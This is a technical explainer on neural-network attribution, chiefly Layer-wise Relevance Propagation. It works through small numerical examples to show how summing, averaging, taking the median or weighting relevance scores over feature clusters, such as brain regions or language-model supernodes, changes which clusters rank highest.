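# Summarising relevance scores over clusters of features: mean, median, weighted sum and what they lose

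## What are relevance scores, and why summarise them by cluster?

A relevance score is a signed number that an attribution method assigns to one feature of a neural network to represent that feature's contribution to one prediction. The feature can be a pixel in a photograph, a column in a table or a unit inside the network. Large networks have thousands or millions of features, too many to read the scores one by one, so researchers group the features into clusters and report a single number for each cluster. This number, the aggregate, is usually the sum, mean or median of the cluster's scores, and sometimes a weighted sum. The choice of aggregate can change which clusters rank highest, even when the underlying scores are the same.

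A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from earlier units by a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a nonlinear step. The most common such step, called ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero. The last layer produces the score, such as how strongly an image resembles a cat or a prediction of tomorrow's temperature. We can't tell from the score alone which inputs produced it.

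Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution narrowly as splitting a single prediction into contributions from each feature. It differs from sensitivity, which measures how far the output moves when an input changes a little (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*). If an output is 0.01 times an input and the input is 1,000, the contribution is 10 while the sensitivity is only 0.01.

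### The propagation rule on a small network

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) is the attribution method that matters most here. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for image classifiers. It starts at the output, whose relevance is the score itself, and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to what each contributed:

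$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

Here $j$ is a unit in the lower layer, $k$ is a unit in the layer above, and $R_k$ is the relevance that $k$ already has. The contribution $z_{jk}$ is the activation (output) of $j$ times the weight from $j$ to $k$. The denominator adds up the contributions of every unit $j'$ that feeds $k$, so the fraction is $j$'s share of that total. The outer sum runs over all the units $k$ that $j$ feeds.

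Take a network with two inputs, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and two hidden units, h1 = x1 + x2 = 3 and h2 = 2·x1 − 0.5·x2 = 1. The output is h1 + 2·h2 = 5. (Both hidden units are positive, so ReLU would leave them alone.)

The output starts with relevance 5. Hidden units h1 and h2 contributed 3 and 2 to the output, so those are their relevances. One layer down, x1 and x2 contributed 1 and 2 to h1's total of 3, so they receive relevances of 1 and 2 from h1. For h2, x1 contributed +2 and x2 contributed −1 to a total of 1, so their shares are 2 and −1. Multiplying those shares by h2's relevance of 2 gives 4 for x1 and −2 for x2. Adding the relevance from both hidden units gives x1 a total of 1 + 4 = 5 and x2 a total of 2 − 2 = 0.

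The score of zero correctly describes x2's net effect, since substituting the hidden units into the output gives 5·x1, with no x2 term. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, point out that in ReLU networks the basic rule gives the same scores as multiplying each input by the slope of the output in that input, which here is 1 × 5 for x1 and 2 × 0 for x2. But x2 does affect the hidden units. It raises h1 and lowers h2, and the two effects cancel at the output. LRP adds up the routes before it gives a score, so the score hides this cancellation even before any features are clustered.

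### Conservation and its leaks

The relevances in this example add up to 5 in every layer: 5 at the output, 3 + 2 in the middle, and 5 + 0 at the inputs. This property is called conservation. *HiLRP* (2026), which adapts LRP to vision transformers, proves it in one line by summing $R_j$ over the whole lower layer and swapping the order of the two sums. The shares of each $k$ then add up to 1, which leaves the total of the layer above. LRP is attractive for clusters largely because conservation makes the summed relevance of a cluster a definite portion of the output. This holds only when the whole cluster is in one layer. A cluster containing both h1 and x1 would have a total of 8, more than the output, because some of x1's relevance came down through h1 and is counted twice.

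In real networks the totals rarely match exactly. One reason is the bias, a constant that a unit adds to its total whatever the input. If h1 has a bias of 1, its output rises to 6, but its inputs still receive only 5 between them, because the denominator is now h1's whole total, including the bias. The remaining 1 stays with the bias. With a bias of −1, the output is 4 and the inputs still receive 5, so the inputs can receive more relevance than the unit had, as well as less. In Bach and colleagues' formula, the fraction of a unit's relevance that reaches its inputs is 1 minus the ratio of the bias to the total.

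The stabiliser, ε, also reduces the total relevance that reaches the inputs. Users of LRP add this constant to the size of the denominator because a denominator close to zero would otherwise produce enormous scores. At ε = 0.01, the value Koenen and Wright used to check their software, the inputs of the small network receive 4.96 of the original 5. At ε = 1 they receive 2.71. Some users set ε high on purpose because the weaker scores fade first, leaving a cleaner picture, but then a cluster's sum no longer means a share of the output.

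Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, cause further problems. *Playing the network backward* (2026) attributes these to layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each token (a word or piece of a word) by a mean and variance that depend on the input, and to attention, whose weights also depend on the input. A common fix is to hold these statistics and weights at their values for the given input. According to *Revisiting LRP* (2025), ignoring the relevance that flows to the signals encoding word order also violates conservation in transformers that add position information at the input.

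Sarpong and Commey list conservation as an axiom that LRP satisfies by construction, with no exception for biases. The formulas of Bach and colleagues are safer to rely on. A quick check is to add up all the scores and compare the total with the output before reading any cluster's sum as a percentage.

Conservation also doesn't guarantee that relevance scores reflect how much each input affects the output. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The rule conserves relevance exactly, but it gives every input the same sign as the output. Applied layer by layer to the small network, it assigns 2.33 to x1 and 2.67 to x2, so x2 ranks first even though the output doesn't depend on it.

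### Negative scores and the positive-only rule

In the basic rule, a negative score means that the feature counted against the output being explained, and −2 is as large an effect as +2. The sign depends on which output is being explained. Bach and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a vertical bar is evidence for a "1", and so is the absence of a horizontal bar at its top, because that bar would make the digit a "7". If the horizontal bar is there, it should count against "1" and for "7".

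A score's sign may not match what a person would expect, because it describes how this classifier used the pixels. In the same paper's photographs of aeroplanes, for example, the tail consistently received negative scores. Signs also compound deeper in a network, so a unit that suppresses something harmful to the output gets a positive score.

Several variants of LRP change how much negative contributions count. The α-β rule weights the positive contributions to a unit by α and the negative ones by β, where α and β add up to 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 keeps only the positive contributions, which is also called the z⁺-rule. In the small network, this doesn't change how h1's relevance is split, but x1 gets all of h2's relevance of 2 because x2's contribution to h2 was negative. The γ-rule is a compromise that multiplies positive network weights by 1 + γ and leaves negative ones unchanged.

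| Rule | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| Basic with ε = 1 | 2.29 | 0.42 | 2.71 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5.00 |
| Positive contributions only | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Absolute size of contributions | 2.33 | 2.67 | 5.00 |

The positive-only rule is appealing if you plan to add scores up later, because they can't cancel. But it can't show that a feature worked against a prediction, and it gives x2 a score of 2 although the output doesn't depend on x2. Neither 0 nor 2 is an error, because the two scores measure different things. A table of cluster values is therefore hard to interpret if it leaves out the rule.

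The gap is even wider between entirely different attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same ranking, 0 means no relation).

### Where feature clusters come from

Some clusters are defined before the network is built. A network that reads brain scans takes in a grid of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels, and an anatomical atlas assigns each voxel to a region such as the hippocampus. The atlas doesn't depend on what the network learned, so there is no particular reason for the voxels in a region to have similar scores. For photographs, an algorithm can draw the regions. XRAI, one of the methods in Sarpong and Commey's survey, segments the image and gives each segment the sum of its pixels' attributions divided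 by its area. The survey treats this as a layer added to the attribution method to help human readers.

Other clusters group similar parts of the model. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across an image. A layer can have hundreds of filters, and some respond to nearly the same edge or texture, so it makes sense to treat those as one.

In tabular data, the usual reason to group features is correlation. Suppose two columns always hold the same value v. A model that gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 makes the same predictions as one that gives them 0.5 each, but the individual scores are 0.9v and 0.1v in the first model and 0.5v each in the second. The pair's total is v in both. This seems to be the strongest reason for grouping features, because here the cluster's score is better determined than the scores of its members.

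The newest kind of cluster comes from research on language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how to draw an attribution graph, a map of the steps from one prompt to one output token. Individual neurons in these models tend to respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts, so the researchers first train a second network to reproduce part of the model's computation using more interpretable units. They also call these units features, and only a few are active at a time. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate outputs, and error terms for what the second network fails to reproduce. An edge carries the source feature's activation times a weight, the same kind of product as $z_{jk}$ in LRP, and the edges coming into a feature add up to its total before the activation threshold.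 The method freezes attention and normalisation to make this addition exact, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did.

These graphs can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, with roughly a hundred features active at each token. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers therefore group nodes into supernodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) defines a supernode as a set of neurons or features corresponding to similar concepts. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the features related to Texas would form one supernode, and features for the surrounding Southern states might form another.

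The number of features in a supernode depends heavily on who groups them. Grouping by hand can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. The 15 hand-annotated graphs that Patel and colleagues used for comparison had about 34 grouped features each, roughly five to a supernode. When the team had a language model group features by their written descriptions, with no limit on how many it considered, it grouped about 208 per graph, at 26 to a supernode. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo instead group features by how they respond to a small set of test prompts. Patel and colleagues' pipeline ignores which layer a feature belongs to, so its supernodes can span layers. Adding up their members' total influence on the output therefore risks the double counting shown above with h1 and x1.

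Clustering features is easy to confuse with clustering samples. The scores form a table with one row per case (a patient, an image, a prompt) and one column per feature. Clustering features groups the columns, which can give each patient one value per brain region, for example. Clustering samples groups the rows, and might separate patients whose predictions depend on the hippocampus from patients whose predictions depend on something else. A study can do both, but only clustering features raises the problem of reducing many features' scores to one.

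### Why one value per cluster

The most obvious reason to summarise relevance scores by cluster is that it makes them easier to read. Higgs and colleagues could plot every score of their test network because it had only three inputs, but they remark that some form of aggregation becomes essential in higher-dimensional applications such as operational weather forecasting. A cluster also tends to have a name, such as "hippocampus", that a neurologist can use, unlike the index of a voxel.

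People also want to rank regions or supernodes to decide which to examine or test first, and a ranking needs one number per item. Clusters also let them compare cases. If a cat is on the left of one photograph and on the right of the next, comparing pixel by pixel is useless, but both photographs contain the cat's face, so its scores can be compared. Similarly, two prompts may activate different individual features for the same concept, and grouping those features lets people compare the concept's scores across prompts.

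Comparing cases often involves a second aggregation, over rows instead of features, so the treatment of signs matters at both steps. Higgs and colleagues summarise each input's importance over several outputs by adding up absolute values. They note that this discards the sign, which most sharply distinguished the families of methods in their tests. The same arithmetic applies to patients. A region that scores +3 in one patient and −3 in another averages 0 if the signs are kept and 3 if they are dropped.

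## What does each way of aggregating measure?

Four small clusters are enough to show how much depends on the aggregate. Suppose a network's output is 10, and LRP has divided it among 55 features in a single layer without losing any on the way. The features fall into four clusters:

- A has five scores of 0.4.
- B has four scores of 0 and one of 3.0.
- C has forty scores of 0.1.
- D has scores of 2.6, 2.2, 0.2, −2.0 and −2.0.

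The table gives five aggregates for each cluster, with the highest value in each column in bold. A weighted sum needs weights, so it comes later.

| Cluster | Features | Sum | Mean | Median | Maximum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| B | 5 | 3.0 | **0.6** | 0.0 | **3.0** | 3.0 |
| C | 40 | **4.0** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| D | 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | **9.0** |

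The sum ranks C first and D last, the mean ranks B first and C last, the median ranks A first and B last, and the sum of absolute values ranks D first and A last. Anyone who picks the aggregate after seeing the table can therefore put any cluster at the top or the bottom. The arithmetic is right in every column, and the rankings differ because each aggregate measures something different about a cluster.

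### The question behind each aggregate

The sum measures how much of the output came from a cluster. If the scores add up to the output, C's sum of 4.0 is 40% of it. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) define this idea formally. They scale relevance so that the whole network's total is 1, give the empty set a relevance of 0, and require the combined relevance of sets that don't overlap to equal the sum of their separate relevances. They compare this to assigning weight or volume to physical objects.

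The comparison with weight works for adding up, but it fails when scores can be negative. Part of an object can't weigh more than the whole, but D's two largest scores add up to 4.8, while all of D's scores add up to 1.0. A cluster's total can also be more than 100% of the output if the rest of the network has a negative total.

Xiong and colleagues also avoid the double counting that occurs when a cluster spans layers. They assign relevance to walks, which are routes through the network that visit one unit per layer. The small network from the first section has four walks: x1 through h1 carries a relevance of 1, x2 through h1 carries 2, x1 through h2 carries 4, and x2 through h2 carries −2. Adding the scores of h1 and x1 gave 8 because the walk through both was counted twice. If we count each walk through either unit only once, the total is 7. This still exceeds the output of 5, but now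 only because the remaining walk carries −2.

The mean answers "how much relevance does each feature have, on average?" Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, used it on 200 annotated photographs of cats and dogs. The animal's head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as its body. We can't conclude from this that the head contributed more in total. In a photograph where the body covers more than 2.5 times as many pixels as the head, a ratio of 2.5 would leave the body with the larger sum. (The next section takes up this dependence on size.)

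A mean also requires a decision about which features count as members. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the attribution of named image segments, such as "mane" or "hooves", over many photographs. Some photographs have no hooves, so the method offers one average that skips those photographs and another that counts them as zero. If hooves appear in two photographs out of ten and score 0.5 in both, the first average is 0.5 and the second is 0.1.

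The same problem occurs for supernodes in a language model, where most features are inactive on any given prompt. Dropping the four zeros from cluster B raises its mean from 0.6 to 3.0 and its median from 0 to 3.0, but leaves its sum, maximum and absolute sum unchanged.

The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted, or the average of the two middle scores if there is an even number of them. It measures the score of a typical member. For B the median is 0, which is the exact score of four of the five features, even though the cluster as a whole contributed 3.0. People usually choose the median because one extreme score can hardly change it.

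The maximum measures the strength of the strongest single piece of support. *T-FIX* (2025), which scores how closely written explanations match the criteria that experts use, justifies the maximum with four requirements. A claim should need to match only one criterion to get credit, weak matches with other criteria shouldn't lower that credit, a claim with one match should keep that match's score, and no combination of partial matches should score higher than the best single match. The second requirement excludes the mean and the fourth excludes the sum. According to *T-FIX*, only the maximum meets all four.

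This argument doesn't transfer easily to relevance scores. *T-FIX* uses scores between 0 and 1, but relevance scores can be negative. A cluster with scores of 0.1 and −5 has a maximum of 0.1, the same as C. Taking the largest absolute value would at least select the −5. The last two requirements also seem wrong for a network in which many weak contributions add up, as they do in C.

The sum of absolute values measures the total relevance in a cluster, both for and against the output. D has 5.0 in favour and 4.0 against, which makes 9.0. Positive and negative scores can't offset each other in this sum, but the cluster values no longer add up to the output. They total 18 over the four clusters, so D has half of the absolute relevance, while its net contribution is a tenth of the output.

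### What happens when clusters merge

Researchers often want to move between levels of detail, for example from small brain regions to whole lobes. Some aggregates allow this without going back to the original scores. The same problem arises in databases when subtotals are combined, and *Data Cube* (Gray, Bosworth and colleagues, 1996) divides aggregates into distributive, algebraic and holistic ones.

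A distributive aggregate of the whole can be worked out from the same aggregate of the parts. The sum is the obvious case. For clusters $c$ that partition the features, with $r_i$ as the relevance score of feature $i$,

$$\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} r_i = \sum_i r_i,$$

because both sides add up the same scores and only the order differs. With conservation, the right-hand side is the output. *A Cube Algebra with Comparative Operations* (2022) spells out the conditions: the groups must be disjoint, and every member must belong to one. If two clusters share a feature, its score counts twice. If pruning has removed features, their relevance is missing from the total.

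The absolute sum works the same way, and the maximum of a merged cluster is the larger of the two maxima. Gray and colleagues point out that the maximum is harder to update when a feature is removed. When a researcher moves a feature from one supernode to another, updating the sums takes one subtraction and one addition. But if that feature had the highest score in its old supernode, finding the new maximum there requires checking all the remaining members.

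The mean is algebraic: it needs a fixed number of extra facts about each part, here just the size. If clusters $P$ and $Q$ have sizes $n_P$ and $n_Q$ and means $m_P$ and $m_Q$, the merged mean is

$$m_{P \cup Q} = \frac{n_P m_P + n_Q m_Q}{n_P + n_Q}.$$

For A and C, this is (5 × 0.4 + 40 × 0.1) / 45, or about 0.13. The unweighted average of the two means is 0.25, almost twice as much. A table of cluster means should therefore include the cluster sizes, which also let a reader recover every sum.

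The median is holistic, meaning that no fixed-size summary of each cluster is enough to calculate the median of a merged cluster. For example, {0, 0, 9} and {0, 0, 0} both have three members and a median of 0. Merging the first with {1, 1, 1} gives {0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 9}, with a median of 1, but merging the second with {1, 1, 1} gives {0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1}, with a median of 0.5. The original medians and sizes only tell us that the merged median lies between the two original medians. If a study publishes only the median for each brain region, readers can't work out the median for a lobe.

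When a study aggregates over both features and cases, the order doesn't matter for sums. Adding up each patient's scores in a region and then adding across patients gives the same total as adding across patients first. Means behave the same way as long as every patient has the same features. The order does matter for medians. Suppose three features score (1, 0, 0) in one patient and (0, 1, 0) in another. Each patient's median is 0, so the average of the medians is 0. Averaging across patients first gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has a median of 0.5.

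*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks the regions within each image and then takes each region's median rank over all images, rather than averaging the attributions first and ranking afterwards, arguing that ranks are more robust when raw attributions vary between images. That is sensible, but a region's median rank also can't be converted back into a share of any output.

### Weighted sums

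A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight before adding:

$$W_c = \sum_i w_{ic}\, r_i,$$

where $w_{ic}$ is the weight of feature $i$ in cluster $c$. It answers "how much relevance is there here, if some features count more than others?" Weights of 1 for every member give the sum, and weights of 1/n, where n is the number of members, give the mean.

The other aggregates also fit this formula. For the median (with an odd number of members) or the maximum, one feature has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. For the absolute sum, every negative score has a weight of −1. But in these three cases the weights depend on the scores, whereas for the sum and the mean they depend only on which features are in the cluster.

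**Membership.** Some clustering algorithms give each item a degree of membership in every cluster. *Introducing Feature-Based Trajectory Clustering, a clustering algorithm for longitudinal data* (2026) has an example with memberships of 0.47, 0.52 and 0.01. The item belongs to the second cluster if we have to pick one, but it lies about halfway between the first two. If it were a feature with a relevance score of 2.0, the three clusters would receive 0.94, 1.04 and 0.02. These add up to 2.0, and the same holds for all features together:

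$$\sum_c W_c = \sum_c \sum_i w_{ic}\, r_i = \sum_i r_i \sum_c w_{ic} = \sum_i r_i.$$

The last step works only if each feature's weights across all the clusters add up to 1. Ordinary clusters are the special case where each feature has a weight of 1 in one cluster and 0 in the others.

This condition is easy to break by accident. The same algorithm squares the memberships when it computes the centre of a cluster. The squares of 0.47, 0.52 and 0.01 add up to 0.49, so reusing them as relevance weights would lose about half of this feature's score. Dividing by the total membership in each cluster also breaks the condition, because it produces a weighted mean, whose weights add up to 1 within each cluster instead of across clusters. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) uses membership weights for clusters of people, so a person can influence the estimated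 benefit for a cluster they aren't finally assigned to. That may well be a better estimate for the cluster, but the estimate isn't a share of a fixed total.

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) explains models that read documents from their text, layout and image. It groups scores by word or image patch, adds up each group, and multiplies the sum by the size of the smallest group divided by the size of that group. This is meant to stop larger groups from looking important merely because they have more features. A single-token word has 768 features, as does a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, so both keep their sums. A three-token word has its sum divided by 3. Since the smallest size is the same for every group, the result is the mean times a constant, and it ranks groups as the mean does.

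**Redundancy.** *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) deals with collections in which near-copies would otherwise have too much influence. One remedy it considers is to give every cluster the same weight and divide that weight equally among its members, which amounts to averaging the cluster means. This makes sense for benchmarks, where each copy brings its full score, but copies of a feature usually share the credit in relevance scores. The two identical columns in the first section had a total of v however the model divided its weights between them. Their sum is already right, and dividing it by two would lower the pair's score only because it has two members.

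A researcher may want to weight features by activation, so that strongly active ones count for more. Gibaru and Nyiri apply this idea inside the propagation rule, before any clustering. Their rule splits a unit's relevance between the inputs that excited it and those that inhibited it, based on the unit's activation relative to the highest in its layer. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier, their rule had the highest faithfulness score of those they tested.

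Weighting the scores in a cluster by activation afterwards is harder to justify, because an LRP contribution is already an activation times a network weight. If one feature has an activation of 4 and a network weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 1 and a network weight of 2, both contribute 2. Multiplying by the activation again makes them 8 and 2. This counts the activation twice, which makes sense only if there is a separate reason to prefer active features.

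**Weighting by the scores' own size.** *NormLime* (2019) combines explanations of many predictions by taking a weighted average of a feature's absolute scores, where each weight is the feature's relative importance within that explanation. Within a single cluster, the equivalent is to weight each score by its share of the cluster's absolute total. B's aggregate is then 3.0, the same as its maximum, because the zeros get no weight. D's is 0.40 with signed scores and 2.18 with absolute scores. This aggregate averages over units of relevance instead of features, so it can be very different from a typical feature's score.

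| Weight on each score | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1/n (mean) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Smallest size divided by n | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Share of the cluster's absolute total, signs kept | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.9 |

Other weights use information from outside the cluster. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) looks at ways to find the words that matter most to a text classifier. Summing a word's scores over all its occurrences favours common words, while averaging them favours rare ones. An earlier proposal multiplies a word's score by a factor that is high when the word matters for one class and low when it matters for many. This factor made little difference in the paper's setting because most words mattered for at most one class. *Explainable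 cluster analysis* (2026) weights importance scores by reliability. It clusters the data many times and gives more weight to scores from runs that separated the clusters well.

All these weights express a judgement about what ought to count. That judgement can't be derived from the scores, so researchers should make it before they see the ranking. If D's five weights can each be anything between 0 and 1, its weighted sum can be anything from −4.0 (keeping only the negative scores) to 5.0 (keeping only the positive ones). At 5.0, D would overtake C and move from last place to first. A researcher who fixes the weights beforehand, for a reason unrelated to the ranking, has made an assumption that others can dispute. If the weights are chosen afterwards, readers can't tell how much of the ranking they were chosen to produce.

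### Two choices from 2026

*A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain signed sum for graph neural networks, whose input is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms of a molecule. Each node has several features, and adding their scores gives one score per node.

The scores come from Aumann–Shapley attribution, which starts from a baseline input $b$, such as all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$. The score of feature $i$ is

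$$r_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 s_i(t)\, dt.$$

Here $s_i(t)$ is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$, a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature. The scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness and corresponds to conservation in LRP.

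For most networks, software has to estimate the integral from a limited number of points, so the total of the scores is slightly off. Suppose the output is x1·x2, with x1 = 2, x2 = 3 and a baseline of zero. The exact scores are 3 and 3, which add up to the output of 6. Sampling the slope at the start of each of ten equal steps gives 2.7 and 2.7, which add up to 5.4, or 0.6 too little. A sum over a cluster includes the errors in the scores of its features.

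Feng and colleagues remove the error by changing the network. They replace ReLU with a quadratic function and normalisation with a simple rescaling, so that the output is a polynomial in the inputs. With L such blocks, the polynomial has degree at most 2^L and its slope has degree at most 2^L − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method, then gives the exact integral from 2^(L−1) well-chosen points. For x1·x2, a single point halfway along the line is enough. Their four-block network needs eight points, after which only rounding error remains. Compared with an ordinary network of nearly the same size, its accuracy was less than one percentage point lower on four datasets and slightly higher on the fifth.

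They keep the signs of the node scores so that evidence against the predicted class stays visible. Summing the feature scores within each node preserves completeness, for the reason given above for partitions. Every node in their graphs has the same number of features, so the sum and the mean would rank the nodes identically. This would no longer hold if the nodes were grouped into parts of different sizes. The exactness guarantee is limited to polynomial networks and the raw class score, so it doesn't cover networks with ReLU or attention, or the probabilities computed from raw scores.

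Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *L2GTX*, use a different aggregate at each of two stages. They explain classifiers of time series, such as recordings of heartbeats. For each recording, an existing tool finds events such as rises, falls and peaks, groups them, and fits a simple linear model to estimate how much each group matters. L2GTX then merges similar groups from different recordings into global clusters. The importance of cluster $j$ in recording $i$, written $M_{ij}$, is the signed sum of the scores that fall into it. Its importance over all N recordings is

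$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |M_{ij}|}.$$

Scores of opposite sign can therefore cancel within a recording but not between recordings. For example, scores of +3 and −3 give 0 if they occur in the same recording, but √6, or about 2.4, if they occur in different recordings.

The formula comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the attribution method LIME and applied the formula to words in documents. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted features that explain many predictions to score higher, which the absolute sum does without a square root. The root never changes a ranking, but it shrinks the gaps. If four clusters had absolute totals of 2, 3, 4 and 9, like A to D, the last would have 50% of the total before taking roots and 37% afterwards. Mekonnen and colleagues draw their clusters as bars that add up to 1, so readers see the smaller gap.

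The square root also affects which recordings L2GTX selects as representative. At each step, it picks the recording whose not-yet-covered clusters have the greatest total importance. With the absolute totals above, it would pick a recording that covers only D (9) over one that covers A and C (2 + 4 = 6). With square roots, it would pick the one that covers A and C, because their total is about 3.4 and D has 3. A recording covers a cluster only if $M_{ij}$ is above 0, but the importance formula uses absolute values. As the formulas stand, a cluster with a negative score in every recording could therefore rank first in importance without any recording covering it. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values from the start.

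Mekonnen and colleagues tested L2GTX on six datasets and found that its faithfulness hardly changed as they merged clusters more aggressively. For one of their two classifiers, it stayed between 0.78 and 0.79 on the heartbeat data. Faithfulness here is the average fit of the linear models for the selected recordings. These models are fitted before any clusters are merged, so merging can affect the average only by changing which recordings are selected. The result is evidence that the individual explanations fit reasonably well, but it doesn't show whether the square root of summed absolute values ranks the clusters correctly.

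## How far does the size of a cluster decide its rank?

A cluster's sum is its size times its mean. Cluster C has eight times as many features as cluster A but only a quarter of A's mean, so its sum is 8 × 1/4 = 2 times as large. Size therefore affects a ranking by sum most when clusters vary more in size than in mean relevance. Brain regions are an extreme case. The white matter of the cerebrum fills well over a hundred times as many voxels as the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe. The amygdala would need well over a hundred times the mean relevance per voxel to match the white matter's sum.

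A cluster can rank first simply because it is big. This is fine if we want each cluster's share of the output, but it's a problem if we want to know where in the brain the signs of a disease are.

Noise makes the problem worse, especially when only positive relevance is kept, as in most of the brain studies below, because the errors can't cancel. If every voxel carries 0.01 of meaningless relevance on average, a region of 100 voxels contains 1 unit of it and a region of 10,000 voxels contains 100. If the errors could also be negative and averaged zero, they would partly cancel, and the typical error in a sum would grow only with the square root of the region's size. The larger region would then have 10 times the error of the smaller one instead of 100 times.

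### Dilution and resolution

Dividing by the number of features removes the advantage of size, but the mean still depends on how many zeros a cluster contains. Adding 45 more zeros to cluster B leaves its sum at 3.0 but cuts its mean from 0.6 to 3.0/50 = 0.06, which moves it from first place to last, behind C. A brain region's mean falls in the same way if its border in the atlas is too wide, or if the disease affects only one corner of the region.

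The mean also depends on how finely we divide the features. If we split B's feature of 3.0 into two features of 1.5, B has six features and its mean falls from 0.6 to 0.5, but its sum stays at 3.0.

For brain scans, this is a question of resolution. One voxel with 2 mm edges covers the same tissue as eight voxels with 1 mm edges. If those eight share its relevance, the mean per voxel falls to an eighth. This happens in every region at once, so the ranking within a study survives, but we can't compare the raw means of two studies that use different voxel sizes. Dividing by cubic millimetres instead of voxels solves this. (A network trained on finer scans may also use different evidence, which no change of units can correct.)

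Features inside a language model have no standard unit of size like the cubic millimetre. If researchers train a larger set of interpretable features, one feature for Texas might split into five narrower ones while the feature for "capital city" stays whole. The Texas supernode would then drop in a ranking by mean even if its total influence stayed the same.

Another way to compare clusters is to divide each cluster's share of the relevance by its share of the features. C has 40% of the relevance and 40 of the 55 features, or 73%, which gives 0.55. B has 30% of the relevance and 9% of the features, which gives 3.3. This ratio ranks clusters as the mean does, because it is the cluster's mean divided by the mean over all features. Unlike the mean, it stays the same if every feature splits into eight, or if the output and all the scores double. It works only when the total relevance is positive,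 and uneven splitting and the zeros added to B still change it.

The means of small clusters are also less reliable. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.2/√n, which is about 0.09 for a cluster of five and 0.03 for a cluster of forty. In a long list of clusters, the smallest will therefore tend to appear at both ends of a ranking by mean, even if the clusters don't really differ. Neighbouring voxels often share their errors, so the error in the mean shrinks less with cluster size than this formula implies, but it still shrinks.

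We could also correct partly for size by dividing the sum by $n^p$, with $p$ between 0 (the sum) and 1 (the mean). C ranks first at $p = 0$, but even a weak correction drops it to second, because B overtakes it at about $p = 0.14$. A overtakes it at $p = 1/3$ and D at $p = 2/3$, which puts C last. Choosing $p = 1/2$ has some justification if errors are independent and average zero, because every cluster's value then has the same typical error. However, noise that is always positive still builds up in large clusters.

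### The comparison behind relevance density

Brain-imaging researchers often report the mean as "relevance density". In an influential early example, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network to distinguish the brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy controls. They had 969 scans from 193 patients and 151 controls, and the network classified about 88% of the test scans correctly. They used LRP to explain the Alzheimer's score of each test scan and compared the sum, density and gain of relevance in each atlas region. The gain is the region's sum divided by its average sum among the healthy controls.

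The sums were highly correlated with region size. This was also true of guided backpropagation, which maps how sensitive the output is to each voxel, so the problem isn't specific to LRP. The sums were still useful for comparing people. In the regions with the largest sums, patients had consistently more LRP relevance than controls, and region size can't explain that difference because both groups are compared on the same regions.

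Gain removes the effect of size without a voxel count, since its numerator and denominator cover the same voxels. But it can rank regions very differently from density. A region with a density of 0.5 in patients and 0.4 in controls has a gain of 1.25, while one with densities of 0.1 and 0.02 has a gain of 5. Gain is also sensitive to small changes in the controls' relevance when that relevance is low. If the second region's control density were 0.01 instead of 0.02, its gain would double to 10 with no change in the patients.

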